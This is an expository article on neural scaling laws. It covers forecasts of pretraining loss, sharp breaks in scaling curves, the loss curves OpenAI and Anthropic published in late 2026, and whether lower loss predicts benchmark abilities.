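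Delphi's regularity owes a lot to its recipe. A fixed rule sets the learning rate and other settings for every budget, and each run ends with its own learning-rate decay, so large and small models should be about equally well trained. But good runs alone don't guarantee reliable forecasts. Delphi was one of the four ladders for which Mlodozeniec and Frei found widely diverging fits. *Meta Models* (2026) compares forecasts for the seven largest Delphi runs. The Marin team's own forecast was off by 0.018 nats on average, while the standard Chinchilla formula, fitted to the small runs, was off by 0.149. The latter error is as large as the gain the original Chinchilla constants predict from a thousand times as much compute.

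A neural network that learned to correct the Chinchilla fit did better still, with an average error of 0.009 nats, although *Meta Models* tested it after the results were known. Its error was 0.005 at 10²¹ FLOP, 0.006 at 10²² and 0.032 at 10²³, so even the best method got much worse over the last factor of ten. Forecasts also depend on the largest of the small runs used in the fit. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, which covers a later stage of training, lets readers remove those runs and see the forecasts get worse.

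### Why a sharp break gives no warning

All these forecasts succeeded because the curve kept its shape between the small runs and the large one. The curve may still change shape at larger scales, and one small experiment shows how hard such a change can be to predict from earlier points. For *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, Ethan Caballero and three colleagues trained small transformers to add four-digit numbers. Performance improved slowly until the training set had about 415 examples, and much faster after that. Even after averaging more than a thousand runs at each size, the team could extrapolate the curve only when they included results from training sets of at least 720 examples.

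More runs would not have solved the problem. Even in a simulation with no noise, extrapolating past the break still required points from 415 examples upwards, right next to the break. Results from before a sharp break fit a smooth curve well, whether the break makes progress faster or slower. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) forecasts a range of possible curves instead of one. This represents the uncertainty better, but the range still depends on what the method's designers assumed about the curves they might meet.

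Task scores often have a break of this kind, because small models get nearly every hard problem wrong and a row of zeros contains no trend. *Hinted Scaling Laws* deals with this by making the test easier until small models get some answers right. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, used three kinds of hint:

- They put the first part of a worked solution in front of the model.
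- They showed the whole solution with some of its words hidden.
- They combined the model's scores for each next token with those of a stronger model that had seen the solution.

Van Adrichem and colleagues varied the amount of help given to the models from none to a great deal. Without help, the Delphi models scored close to zero on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, until training compute reached 10²² FLOP. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upwards scored above 7%. More help had much the same effect as more compute, so they fitted one S-shaped curve to both and used it to forecast scores without help.

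Using the third kind of hint and models with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, they forecast the 10²³ FLOP model's score of 25.9% to within 3 percentage points. An ordinary fit to the same models' scores was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when it included models of up to 10²² FLOP. Across Delphi and four families of finished models, on three sets of problems, the other two kinds of hint reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. This comparison excludes cases in which every model scored zero without hints or every model scored above zero.

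Hints work here because the researchers know what a correct solution looks like and can supply part of it. With that help, small models can reach performance that would otherwise appear only beyond the break. Researchers have no comparable way to use a small model to observe how loss behaves at 10²⁷ FLOP, so hints make forecasts of task scores more reliable but don't help predict a break in the loss curve.

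### A limit or a badly tuned run?

Suppose a developer uses a thousand times Chinchilla's compute and gets a loss of 1.86. This matches the refit's prediction but is 0.09 nats worse than the original constants predict, so someone using those constants might conclude that scaling has reached its limit. A loss above the curve needs explaining only if it is higher than every forecast from fits that match the smaller runs, with some allowance for variation between identical runs.

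If a large model's loss is higher than the scaling curve predicts, the developer can train the model again with a different learning rate or batch size. If the loss returns to the curve, the original run was badly tuned. One bad run is also weak evidence of a limit if larger models trained later match the curve. A gap that widens with each increase in size looks more like a limit, but the same pattern can appear when settings that suit small models become less suitable as models grow. To tell the two apart, the developer has to tune the settings separately at several sizes and check whether the gap remains. The evidence would be stronger still if developers with different recipes found that loss departed from the curve at about the same scale.

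It helps to scale up in small steps. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers regularly trained the next-largest model in their ladder and adopted a new baseline only if the result matched the projection. When a model misses its projection after a small step, its developer can realistically investigate why. Beam's developers also repeated text in their small models' training the way they would have to for the final model. Small runs normally use only fresh text, so a large model trained on repeated text may have a higher loss than their curve predicts, even with perfect settings. That miss would come from a shortage of text, and more text would remove it.

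OpenAI's report says that power laws hold for "properly-trained" models. The condition is reasonable, but a developer could dismiss any disappointing run as improperly trained. That excuse is harder to use if the developer registers the training recipe and the forecast before the run starts. The condition also makes a success more informative than a failure, because a loss at or below the forecast means that no unforeseen slowdown had begun at that scale, whereas a higher loss could come from either a slowdown or improper training. Telling the two apart takes several more runs of nearly the same size, and few developers can pay for even one at the largest scales.

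## Has pretraining at the leading companies slowed down?

In one week of November 2024, three news organisations reported that the newest and largest models had disappointed the companies training them. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall*, a round-up of those stories, quotes The Information on Orion, the model OpenAI was then preparing. Orion outperformed OpenAI's earlier models, but employees who had tried it saw a much smaller improvement than from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and it may not have improved at all at coding. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left the company, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had "plateaued". Bloomberg reported, in an article republished by NDTV, that Google's next version of Gemini was falling short of internal expectations and that Anthropic had found Claude 3.5 Opus beat the older Opus by less than it should have, given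 its size and cost.

The Information concluded that GPT models were improving more slowly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on social media, "There is no wall." Neither side published measurements. The reports relied on anonymous employees who compared a new model with what they had hoped for, and the reports didn't include the model's loss, its compute or a forecast it had missed. Bloomberg's sources blamed Orion's weak coding partly on a lack of code to train on, which would be a data shortage rather than a failure of the scaling law.

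OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) describes it as the company's largest model and a step forward in scaling up pretraining. GPT-4.5 scored 62.5% on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, and 36.7% on the AIME mathematics competition, compared with 38.2% and 9.3% for the earlier GPT-4o. But o3-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, scored 87.3% on AIME, and tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* puts o3-mini's price at a fiftieth of GPT-4.5's. Within a month and a half of releasing GPT-4.5, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model.

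According to Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025), pretraining "may have hit a wall". The same article quotes Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, who argued more narrowly that pretraining was not the best use of compute in 2025 because the reasoning model o1 was better than GPT-4.5 on most problems. This claim about relative returns could be true even if GPT-4.5's loss had fallen as far as the scaling law predicted.

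### OpenAI's loss curve

Weights & Biases, a company that sells software for tracking training runs, reports that OpenAI's staff judged GPT-4.5 mainly by its loss on internal code, because questions from public tests may have been in models' training data. OpenAI kept its loss figures private until 22 November 2026, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the base-model losses of 13 models, all measured on the same held-out code from OpenAI's own codebase. Pachocki wanted developers to adopt loss as a shared measure for safety standards, and thought this justified giving competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

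The table lists some of the values. Those with three decimals come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press report on both companies' data. The last column converts each loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model assigns to the correct token.

| OpenAI model | Date | Loss (nats) | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 37% |
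| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 41% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

The slowdown that people described in 2024 was real, but those who expected it to last were wrong. As Don't Worry About the Vase points out, GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, a model almost three years older, and improvement resumed only with GPT-5.3. Between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by about 0.15 nats, nearly twice the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and almost all of that decline came in 2026.

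METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimated the size of the change two days after OpenAI published. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits the loss with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss falls by about 0.022 nats a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes the unreleased model.

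The ratio of 7.1 is imprecise. At most 13 points are split between two lines, so at least one line is based on six or fewer. Several points may also not be independent. GPT-4o and o1 have practically the same loss, as expected if OpenAI built both on the same pretrained network or a lightly updated one. The earlier line also averages two very different periods, since loss fell by about 0.08 nats from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and then had hardly any net change for almost three years. According to 机器之心, METR itself gives a range of 4 to 10 for the ratio. There is a bend whatever the exact ratio, because no reasonable line through the models up to GPT-5.2 comes close to 0.761.

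### Dates on the axis

These charts plot loss against date, not compute. A flat stretch could therefore mean either that extra compute failed to lower the loss, which would be evidence against the scaling law, or that the company added little compute. Raschka takes OpenAI's data as confirmation that pretraining is not plateauing, but would like to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis.

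OpenAI has not published that plot, but outside estimates suggest what it would look like. tmychow writes that for two years after GPT-4, OpenAI released only smaller models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most of the best models from all companies in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before. Tripling the compute removes only about 15% of the excess loss under the published Chinchilla constants.

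OpenAI had a good reason to hold back on pretraining. Epoch AI calculates that new post-training methods let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, a model that cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train could be matched for $22 million in all. Applying the new methods to a network as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and more experiments than OpenAI could spare, so it applied them to smaller ones. In the table, o3 has a higher loss (0.902) than GPT-4.5 (0.876), which was released two months earlier, because OpenAI had gone back to a smaller model.

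GPT-4.5 is therefore the only real test of scaling in the flat period. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the model's compute, but half a generation at Epoch AI's rate would be about ten times GPT-4's. By the Chinchilla formula, that increase should remove about 30% of the excess loss. The loss fell by about 0.034 nats. If that was 30% of the excess, GPT-4 had only 0.11 nats of excess loss left, and the floor for this code is near 0.80. An analyst in February 2025 could easily have made this rough calculation and wrongly concluded that pretraining on code was nearly finished.

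GPT-6.2 Astra is at 0.761, below that supposed floor, so at least one of the assumptions was wrong. GPT-4.5 may have used less than ten times the compute, loss on code may fall more slowly with compute than the Chinchilla formula implies for web text, or GPT-4.5 may have done worse than its own scaling curve predicted. Bloomberg's story of missing code data fits the last explanation. The test text is code, so a shortage of code in training would hurt GPT-4.5 more here than on factual knowledge, where it did well.

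Release dates also distort comparisons of progress over time. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI finished Orion's initial training in September 2024, five months before the release. If a company held back a finished model for a year, a chart of its released models would stay flat for that year even if its ability to lower the loss had not changed.

### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic answered with data of its own on 4 December 2026. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models since 2023. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, was the first author of the 2020 scaling study. These are some of the values that 机器之心 reports:

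| Anthropic model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | early 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Unreleased internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
| Unreleased internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
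| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Anthropic's loss of 0.225 and OpenAI's of 0.732 don't show which company has the better predictor, because the two measured loss on different texts. A text full of repeated or formulaic passages gives every model a low loss. The companies' tokenizers may also differ. The percentages by which the two curves have fallen are hard to compare too, because the lowest possible loss depends on the text and is unknown for both.

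The shapes of the two companies' loss curves can still be roughly compared. Suppose one company's loss could be converted into the other's by multiplying by one constant and adding another. The conversion would stretch and shift the curve, but any bend would keep its date, and the ratio of the slopes before and after it would stay the same. Losses on real texts don't convert this neatly, because a model can improve on one kind of text and not another, but the comparison is good enough to check whether both companies sped up at about the same time.

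Anthropic's loss may also have started falling faster, though the change is much more gradual than OpenAI's. It fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.025 a year from there to Mythos Preview, and 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to the internal model of November. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news summary, reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

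Some of the late steepness comes from mixing two kinds of date. The chart plots a released model when customers get it and an internal model when the company has it, which is earlier. Anthropic's best released model at the start of December, Claude Fable 5.2, had a loss of 0.237, and an internal model had already come within 0.001 of that in August. Among released models alone, the loss has fallen by 0.013 since Mythos Preview, about half the drop with internal models included. METR avoided this problem for OpenAI by leaving out the internal model, and the bend there remained.

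Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect and another author of the 2020 study, said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, many of them far less, including some that were the most capable when they came out. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms have contributed more than larger runs. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run.

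This weakens one argument for optimism about scaling. If the loss fell mainly because the recipe improved, the fall doesn't show that adding compute to a fixed recipe still lowers loss as the scaling law predicts. On a chart of loss against compute, Anthropic's models would move mostly down, from one curve to a better one, and not far to the right along any curve. The published data refute the claim that pretraining had stopped improving for good, but they are much weaker evidence about the effect of scaling, such as what a run with a hundred times the compute would achieve.

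Compute per run is getting harder to define. Anthropic still uses huge amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic training data and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's training compute should include the compute used for the larger model that wrote its training text. If it should, some of the apparent gain from better algorithms really comes from compute that the usual count leaves out.

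### Why did OpenAI's loss fall so fast?

One explanation is that research has become faster. Don't Worry About the Vase takes OpenAI's figures as further evidence that AI progress is accelerating and will probably keep accelerating. If so, the steep slope should last and appear at every company with similar tools.

In a forum post, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation, arguing that the bend fits what is publicly known about OpenAI, which had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model of about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI had meanwhile accumulated far more compute than its training runs were using. Once it solved its pretraining problems, it could apply the accumulated research and the spare compute together in a few runs of increasing size. gw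 puts Spud and GPT-6.2 five to six months apart, which leaves enough time for one of the largest runs, since these usually take three to four months. gw calls this account the null hypothesis that other explanations have to beat, but doesn't insist that it is what happened.

Epoch AI described the conditions for such a catch-up in September 2025, before anyone outside OpenAI had seen the loss data. Companies were still building data centres, but their training runs had stopped growing much, so more compute was becoming available for each run and scaling "could come back with a vengeance". Because Epoch AI made this forecast in advance, it deserves more weight than an explanation fitted to the data afterwards.

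The backlog account would also explain the difference between the two companies. A steady decline of 0.04 nats a year from GPT-4 onwards would have brought OpenAI to 0.761 in November 2026 as well. On this reading, OpenAI's underlying ability to lower the loss improved at about that pace throughout, but the improvement did not show while it released models on small networks, and then appeared all at once. Anthropic never had as long a flat stretch, so it had less to catch up on. If research had simply become several times faster across the industry, Anthropic's curve should have bent about as sharply as OpenAI's.

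This is evidence against faster research being the whole explanation, but it could still be part of it. Next year's models should help distinguish faster research from a backlog, because a backlog would run out and the slope should then return to something closer to 0.04. OpenAI's unreleased model already provides a little evidence. It is 0.029 nats below GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly two months of progress at METR's steep rate, so the fast decline had not ended by November.

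The bend in OpenAI's chart could also be a measurement artefact, which concerns Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes about AI scaling. Don't Worry About the Vase considers this unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits to using only a small amount of held-out data. It adds that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the chart may not correct for this.

The newer tokenizer has about twice the vocabulary, so it tends to split the same text into fewer, longer tokens. If it cuts the test code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 is equivalent to 0.958 on the new scale. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would then be an improvement of 0.054 nats, of which the chart shows only 0.006. The same correction would raise the earlier estimate of GPT-4.5's gain over GPT-4 from 0.034 to 0.082 nats and lower the inferred floor from about 0.80 to about 0.68, in which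 case GPT-4.5 might have been exactly as good as the scaling law predicted.

A tokenizer change in 2024 can make the early part of the curve look too flat, but it can't produce the fall in 2026. A tokenizer could explain that fall only if OpenAI had switched again, to one with shorter tokens. The small test set is also unlikely to explain it just by happening to be easy. All the models are tested on the same code, so an easy sample lowers every loss, and most of the effect cancels when models are compared.

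A small sample from one codebase has other weaknesses. If the newer models' training data included fragments of that code, or close copies, the models would have partly memorized the answers, and the loss would drop suddenly without any gain on unfamiliar code. A larger share of code in the training mix would also improve results on this test more than on ordinary prose, and Raschka lists the share of code among the unglamorous choices that may still bring gains. A second test set of recent prose would expose either problem. For now, Anthropic's somewhat steeper curve in 2026, on different text, is modest evidence that the effect isn't entirely an accident of OpenAI's sample.

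### Loss as a yardstick between companies

Pachocki wants developers to compare their losses, but critics replied within days that the losses aren't comparable. *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (O'Shei, 2026) lists tokenizer design, vocabulary size and the choice of text as factors that change a model's loss without changing its capacity. Measuring loss per byte of a shared text would correct for the first two. The choice of text would still affect the results, because a company that trains on similar material gets a better score, and once a test text is public, any company may end up training on it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to give independent evaluators access much like an employee's. These evaluators could test both companies' base models on the same private text, which would probably give the first useful comparison.

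Kaplan's objections apply when a limit depends on pretraining loss. This loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds afterwards, so OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but very different abilities. METR's note of 5 December suggests a related reason why capability indices show no bend in early 2026: models also differ in how well they use a long answer, which a base model's loss doesn't measure.

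He also expects developers to let their reported loss get worse. People usually inflate a measure that others judge them by, but under an agreed ceiling on pretraining, a company gains by looking weaker than it is. 机器之心 lists the methods Kaplan describes:

- A developer can change how the learning rate decays at the end of pretraining, since less decay leaves a higher loss.
- It can train with additional objectives, or with one that doesn't measure next-token error at all, such as text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage step by step.
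- It can let the format of the test text drift away from the format of its training data, so that the model stumbles over the layout.

None of these has to weaken the final model that customers use, and customers don't pay for pretraining loss, so a worse loss figure does the developer almost no harm. A developer could also move some ordinary next-token training into the later reinforcement learning stage, so the base model's loss would not reflect it. According to Kaplan, faking a low score on a broad set of tasks is harder, because the company has to either sell a worse product or lie about it.

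The loss curves published in November and December 2026 matter to anyone looking for the end of scaling, because the companies did most of the training before any common limit was under discussion, when they had every reason to want a low loss. If the companies later adopt common limits, a published curve that flattens just above the limit could reflect a technical plateau, a deliberate pause or a change in how the developer finishes its runs. Loss data from the earlier, unregulated period may therefore be the cleanest of this kind that outsiders ever get.

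AI100, a Stanford project in which a panel of experts assesses the state of artificial intelligence every few years, concluded in its November 2026 report that scaling is reaching limits. This is hard to defend if it refers to pretraining loss at the leading companies, because OpenAI's loss had its largest recorded fall that year and Anthropic's was still falling. The conclusion is easier to defend if it refers to compute alone, since neither company has shown how much of the improvement came from larger runs, and McCandlish's figures suggest that much of Anthropic's did not. OpenAI could settle much of the question by adding the training compute of each of the 13 models to its data.

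## Does a lower loss tell us what a model will be able to do?

Scaling laws forecast loss, but nobody can tell from a loss of 1.9 nats whether a model can translate a contract or find a bug in a program. In 2024, critics of scaling argued that users care about what a model can do and hardly care how well it predicts the next token. They argued that models have gained abilities as they grew, but not along any regular curve, and that no known law guarantees the next model will gain more. If they are right, loss could keep falling exactly as forecast while models stop becoming more useful.

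Loss and ability are defined differently, so it takes experiments to find out how closely abilities follow loss or compute. The results depend heavily on how researchers score the tests.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports an early example, a significant jump in arithmetic accuracy between the model's 13-billion-parameter and 175-billion-parameter versions. The larger version was reliable at two-digit arithmetic and got about a quarter of four-digit problems right.

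*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. As compute increases, the score stays at the level of guessing up to some threshold, then climbs well above that level. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 crossed the threshold at about 2 × 10²² FLOP and Google's LaMDA at about 10²³, so the threshold doesn't depend only on the task. Wei and colleagues expect better training data to lower it.

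One of their cases shows how easily a flat score can be mistaken for a limit. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing, even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested training a different kind of model of similar size. Google's PaLM, trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, then did better than guessing without such a redesign. Before PaLM, an analyst could reasonably have concluded that scaling did not help with this task. A score stuck at the guessing level is therefore very weak evidence of a limit, since every emergent ability starts at that level.

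### Does the scoring create the jump?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the models improve smoothly and that all-or-nothing scoring makes the improvement look sudden. Under such scoring, one wrong token spoils an answer, just as one wrong step spoils a long task. A model that gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, therefore gets an L-token answer right with probability p^L. The table applies this formula to ten-token answers.

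| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 34.9% |
| 98% | 0.2 | 81.7% |

As a model's accuracy per token rises from 80% to 98%, the share of whole answers it gets right rises from 11% to 82%. A model with 60% accuracy per token will more likely than not score zero on a test of 100 questions. If it does, it will look no better than a model that cannot do the task at all, even though it gets most of the tokens right.

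Schaeffer and his co-authors tested the idea on four models of the GPT-3 family, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. The ability seemed to appear suddenly when they counted only fully correct answers, but performance improved smoothly with size when they counted the wrong tokens in the same answers. Using a larger set of questions, they also found that even the small models got more whole answers right than they would by chance.

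They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had listed there appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only when the model gives the correct multiple-choice option the highest probability. This share is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use those rules. The more direct evidence is that sudden gains by LaMDA disappeared when the team rescored the same tasks with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

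Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and found it incomplete. On six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers improved even among models whose scores were still close to chance. But jumps also occur on classification tasks, where the model picks a single answer and doesn't have to get a long sequence of tokens right. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) adds a counterexample. On two sets of exam questions, MMLU and the Chinese C-Eval, performance improved abruptly once pretraining loss fell below a certain value, even when measured by the Brier score or the probability of the correct answer.

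The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the question of whether an ability should still count as emergent if it looks sudden under one measure and gradual under another. For users, the all-or-nothing measure is often the right one. An invoice total with one wrong digit is useless, and counting wrong digits treats an error in the thousands the same as an error in the units. The smoother measure is more useful to forecasters because it shows progress before the ability is good enough to use.

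Even then, a small error in predicted per-token accuracy can become a large error in the predicted score. If a developer expects 93% accuracy per token and gets 90%, the score on ten-token answers is 35% instead of 48%. That could look like a serious slowdown, although the forecast of per-token accuracy was only three percentage points off.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict from loss, even though they should be easier to forecast because the model only has to pick one of a few options. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the calculation from loss to score and found the step at which most of the predictability disappears.

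The calculation starts with the probability the model gives to the correct answer among everything it could write next. The testing software then keeps only the listed options, rescales their probabilities to add up to 100%, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. The invented example below shows what can go wrong.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 2% | 4% |
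| Probability of wrong option A | 1% | 6% |
| Probability of wrong option B | 1% | 1% |
| Probability of wrong option C | 1% | 1% |
| Correct option's share of the four | 40% | 33% |
| Model's choice | Correct | Wrong |

The larger model gives the correct answer twice as much probability as the smaller model does, so its loss on that answer is 0.69 nats lower. It still gets the question wrong, because the probability of option A rose even more. A model that has learned that the answer should be a river will give more probability to every river on the list. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute grows.

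They used five families of open models and twelve benchmarks, and checked how closely the result on each question followed training compute. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the logarithm of the correct answer's probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. After the rescaling, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high, and the share fell again when a single option was chosen. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

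The Brier score also followed compute too loosely for a good forecast, because it too depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. This doesn't contradict the result for LaMDA, since a measure can turn a jump into a gradual rise and still be hard to predict from compute. Averaging over many questions doesn't solve the problem either, because shifts in probability between wrong options on one question need not cancel out those on another. A forecaster would have to predict the probability of each wrong option on each question, and these can vary by several orders of magnitude for a given probability of the correct option.

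### Averages and single tasks

Averages over many different tasks are more predictable. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text. They related the share of wrong answers to the loss L with the formula

Error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

At a high loss the last term is close to zero, so the error is about ε, roughly the error rate of guessing. As the loss falls, the term grows and the error drops. The team fitted ε, k and γ to six models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and forecast the error of a model with 6.9 billion, which took 20 times as much compute as the six together. The table shows how far off the forecasts were, as a percentage of the true error rate.

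| Training text | Average of 17 tasks | Average of 46 tasks | MMLU | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.42% | 0.76% | 2.82% | 16.80% | 79.58% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 2.10% | 0.12% | 8.44% | 25.73% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 2.76% | 0.77% | 1.92% | 81.96% |

The average results are impressive, but the choice of tasks helped. The 17 tasks are those on which a model with 154 million parameters already beat guessing by ten points, which excludes any ability that appears only at larger scales. The forecast also needed a fairly large model in the fit. Without the 1.4-billion-parameter model, its error rose from 0.05% to 10.64%.

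The MMLU forecasts were probably accurate only because scores had not yet begun to rise. The 6.9-billion-parameter models used about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and Wei and colleagues report that models below roughly 10²² FLOP do no better than guessing on MMLU. On HellaSwag, where models choose the most sensible continuation of a short text, two of the three forecasts missed by about 80%.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined the same 46 tasks one by one and found that only 18 (39%) improved along a smooth, predictable curve. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, varied too much to show a clear curve, showed no trend or rose suddenly. Larger models therefore did improve on some of these 28 tasks, but irregularly. The results support the critics' claim that new abilities follow no general law. Sudden gains on different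 tasks at different scales can combine into a gradual rise in the average, so the average can rise steadily even when nobody knows which task the next model will master.

The choice of text for measuring loss can reverse a comparison between models. Lourie and colleagues compared models with the same loss on web text and found that those trained on RedPajama did better than those trained on C4 on CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation. When they instead compared models with the same loss on program code, those trained on C4 did better.

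Experimental details can also affect the trend. Lourie and colleagues compared two research groups' results on ten tasks that both had used, and found clearly different trends on three. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction with scale for one group, which had used fewer answer options per question, and improved cleanly for the other. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group saw no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

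Loss is a much better guide when the training text stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and others that models trained on the same data to the same pretraining loss have equal abilities, whatever their size, architecture or tokenizer. An ability could still appear suddenly, because the models can all gain it at the same loss without anyone knowing in advance what that loss is. The finding also doesn't extend to a company's successive models, because their training data change and post-training can add abilities at equal loss.

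### Forecasting scores without loss

If the step from loss to score is so unreliable, a forecaster might do better to leave it out. A team at Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted scores directly to training compute. They ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. For a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, their formula is

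−log Q = A / C^α

Q is the accuracy, rescaled so that guessing counts as zero, C is the training compute, and the team fitted A and α separately for each benchmark. For example, if each tenfold increase in compute halves −log Q, accuracy can rise from 0.2% to 4%, 20%, 45%, 67%, 82% and then 90%. The same formula therefore produces both the apparent jump and the later slowdown. Krajewski and colleagues chose it because it fitted the data, but the 2023 argument about ten-token answers leads to the same form, because if the loss per token falls as a power law, −log(p^L) does too.

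The team fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and tested it on models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The forecasts missed by 2.0 percentage points on average and by 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Two-step methods, which first predicted the model's loss on the correct answers and then converted it into a score, made errors about three times as large. These methods had often fitted the smaller models better, but the errors of the two steps compounded in extrapolation.

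A factor of 6.7 is modest compared with the factor of 300 over which the Marin project forecast loss. Krajewski and colleagues recall that OpenAI went further on a single benchmark before GPT-4's release, forecasting the model's results on a coding test from models with a thousandth of the compute. They also note that some individual problems did not follow the smooth overall trend.

The Apple formula works only once a model scores above chance. The team left out runs that beat chance by less than five points, so the formula cannot predict when models will first show a new ability. It also holds only for a given mix of training data. When the team trained on C4 alone, mathematics and coding scores stayed at chance however much compute they used. Someone who didn't know what was in the data could mistake this for a limit to scaling.

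The main formula assumes that every benchmark score can reach 100%, so it will forecast further gains even if real scores have stopped rising. A plateau would appear only as a growing gap between forecast and actual scores. An extended version of the formula allows for a lower ceiling, which is more realistic for tests with mistakes in the answer key.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, replaced fixed formulas with a small neural network. They trained it on the records of 144 public training runs, with scores on 66 tasks at many points in each run. The network predicts the scores for the rest of a new run from the scores in its first fifth and the language model's probabilities for 256,000 individual tokens. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped curve that predicts scores from loss, even though Hu and colleagues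 supplied the curve with the true future loss.

About 90% of the improvement came from replacing the fixed curve with a flexible network that learns from earlier scores, and about 10% from the probabilities of individual tokens. When Hu and colleagues gave the network the average probability instead, it did no better than with the scores alone. Two models can have the same average even if one is moderately good on all tokens and the other is excellent on some and poor on the rest.

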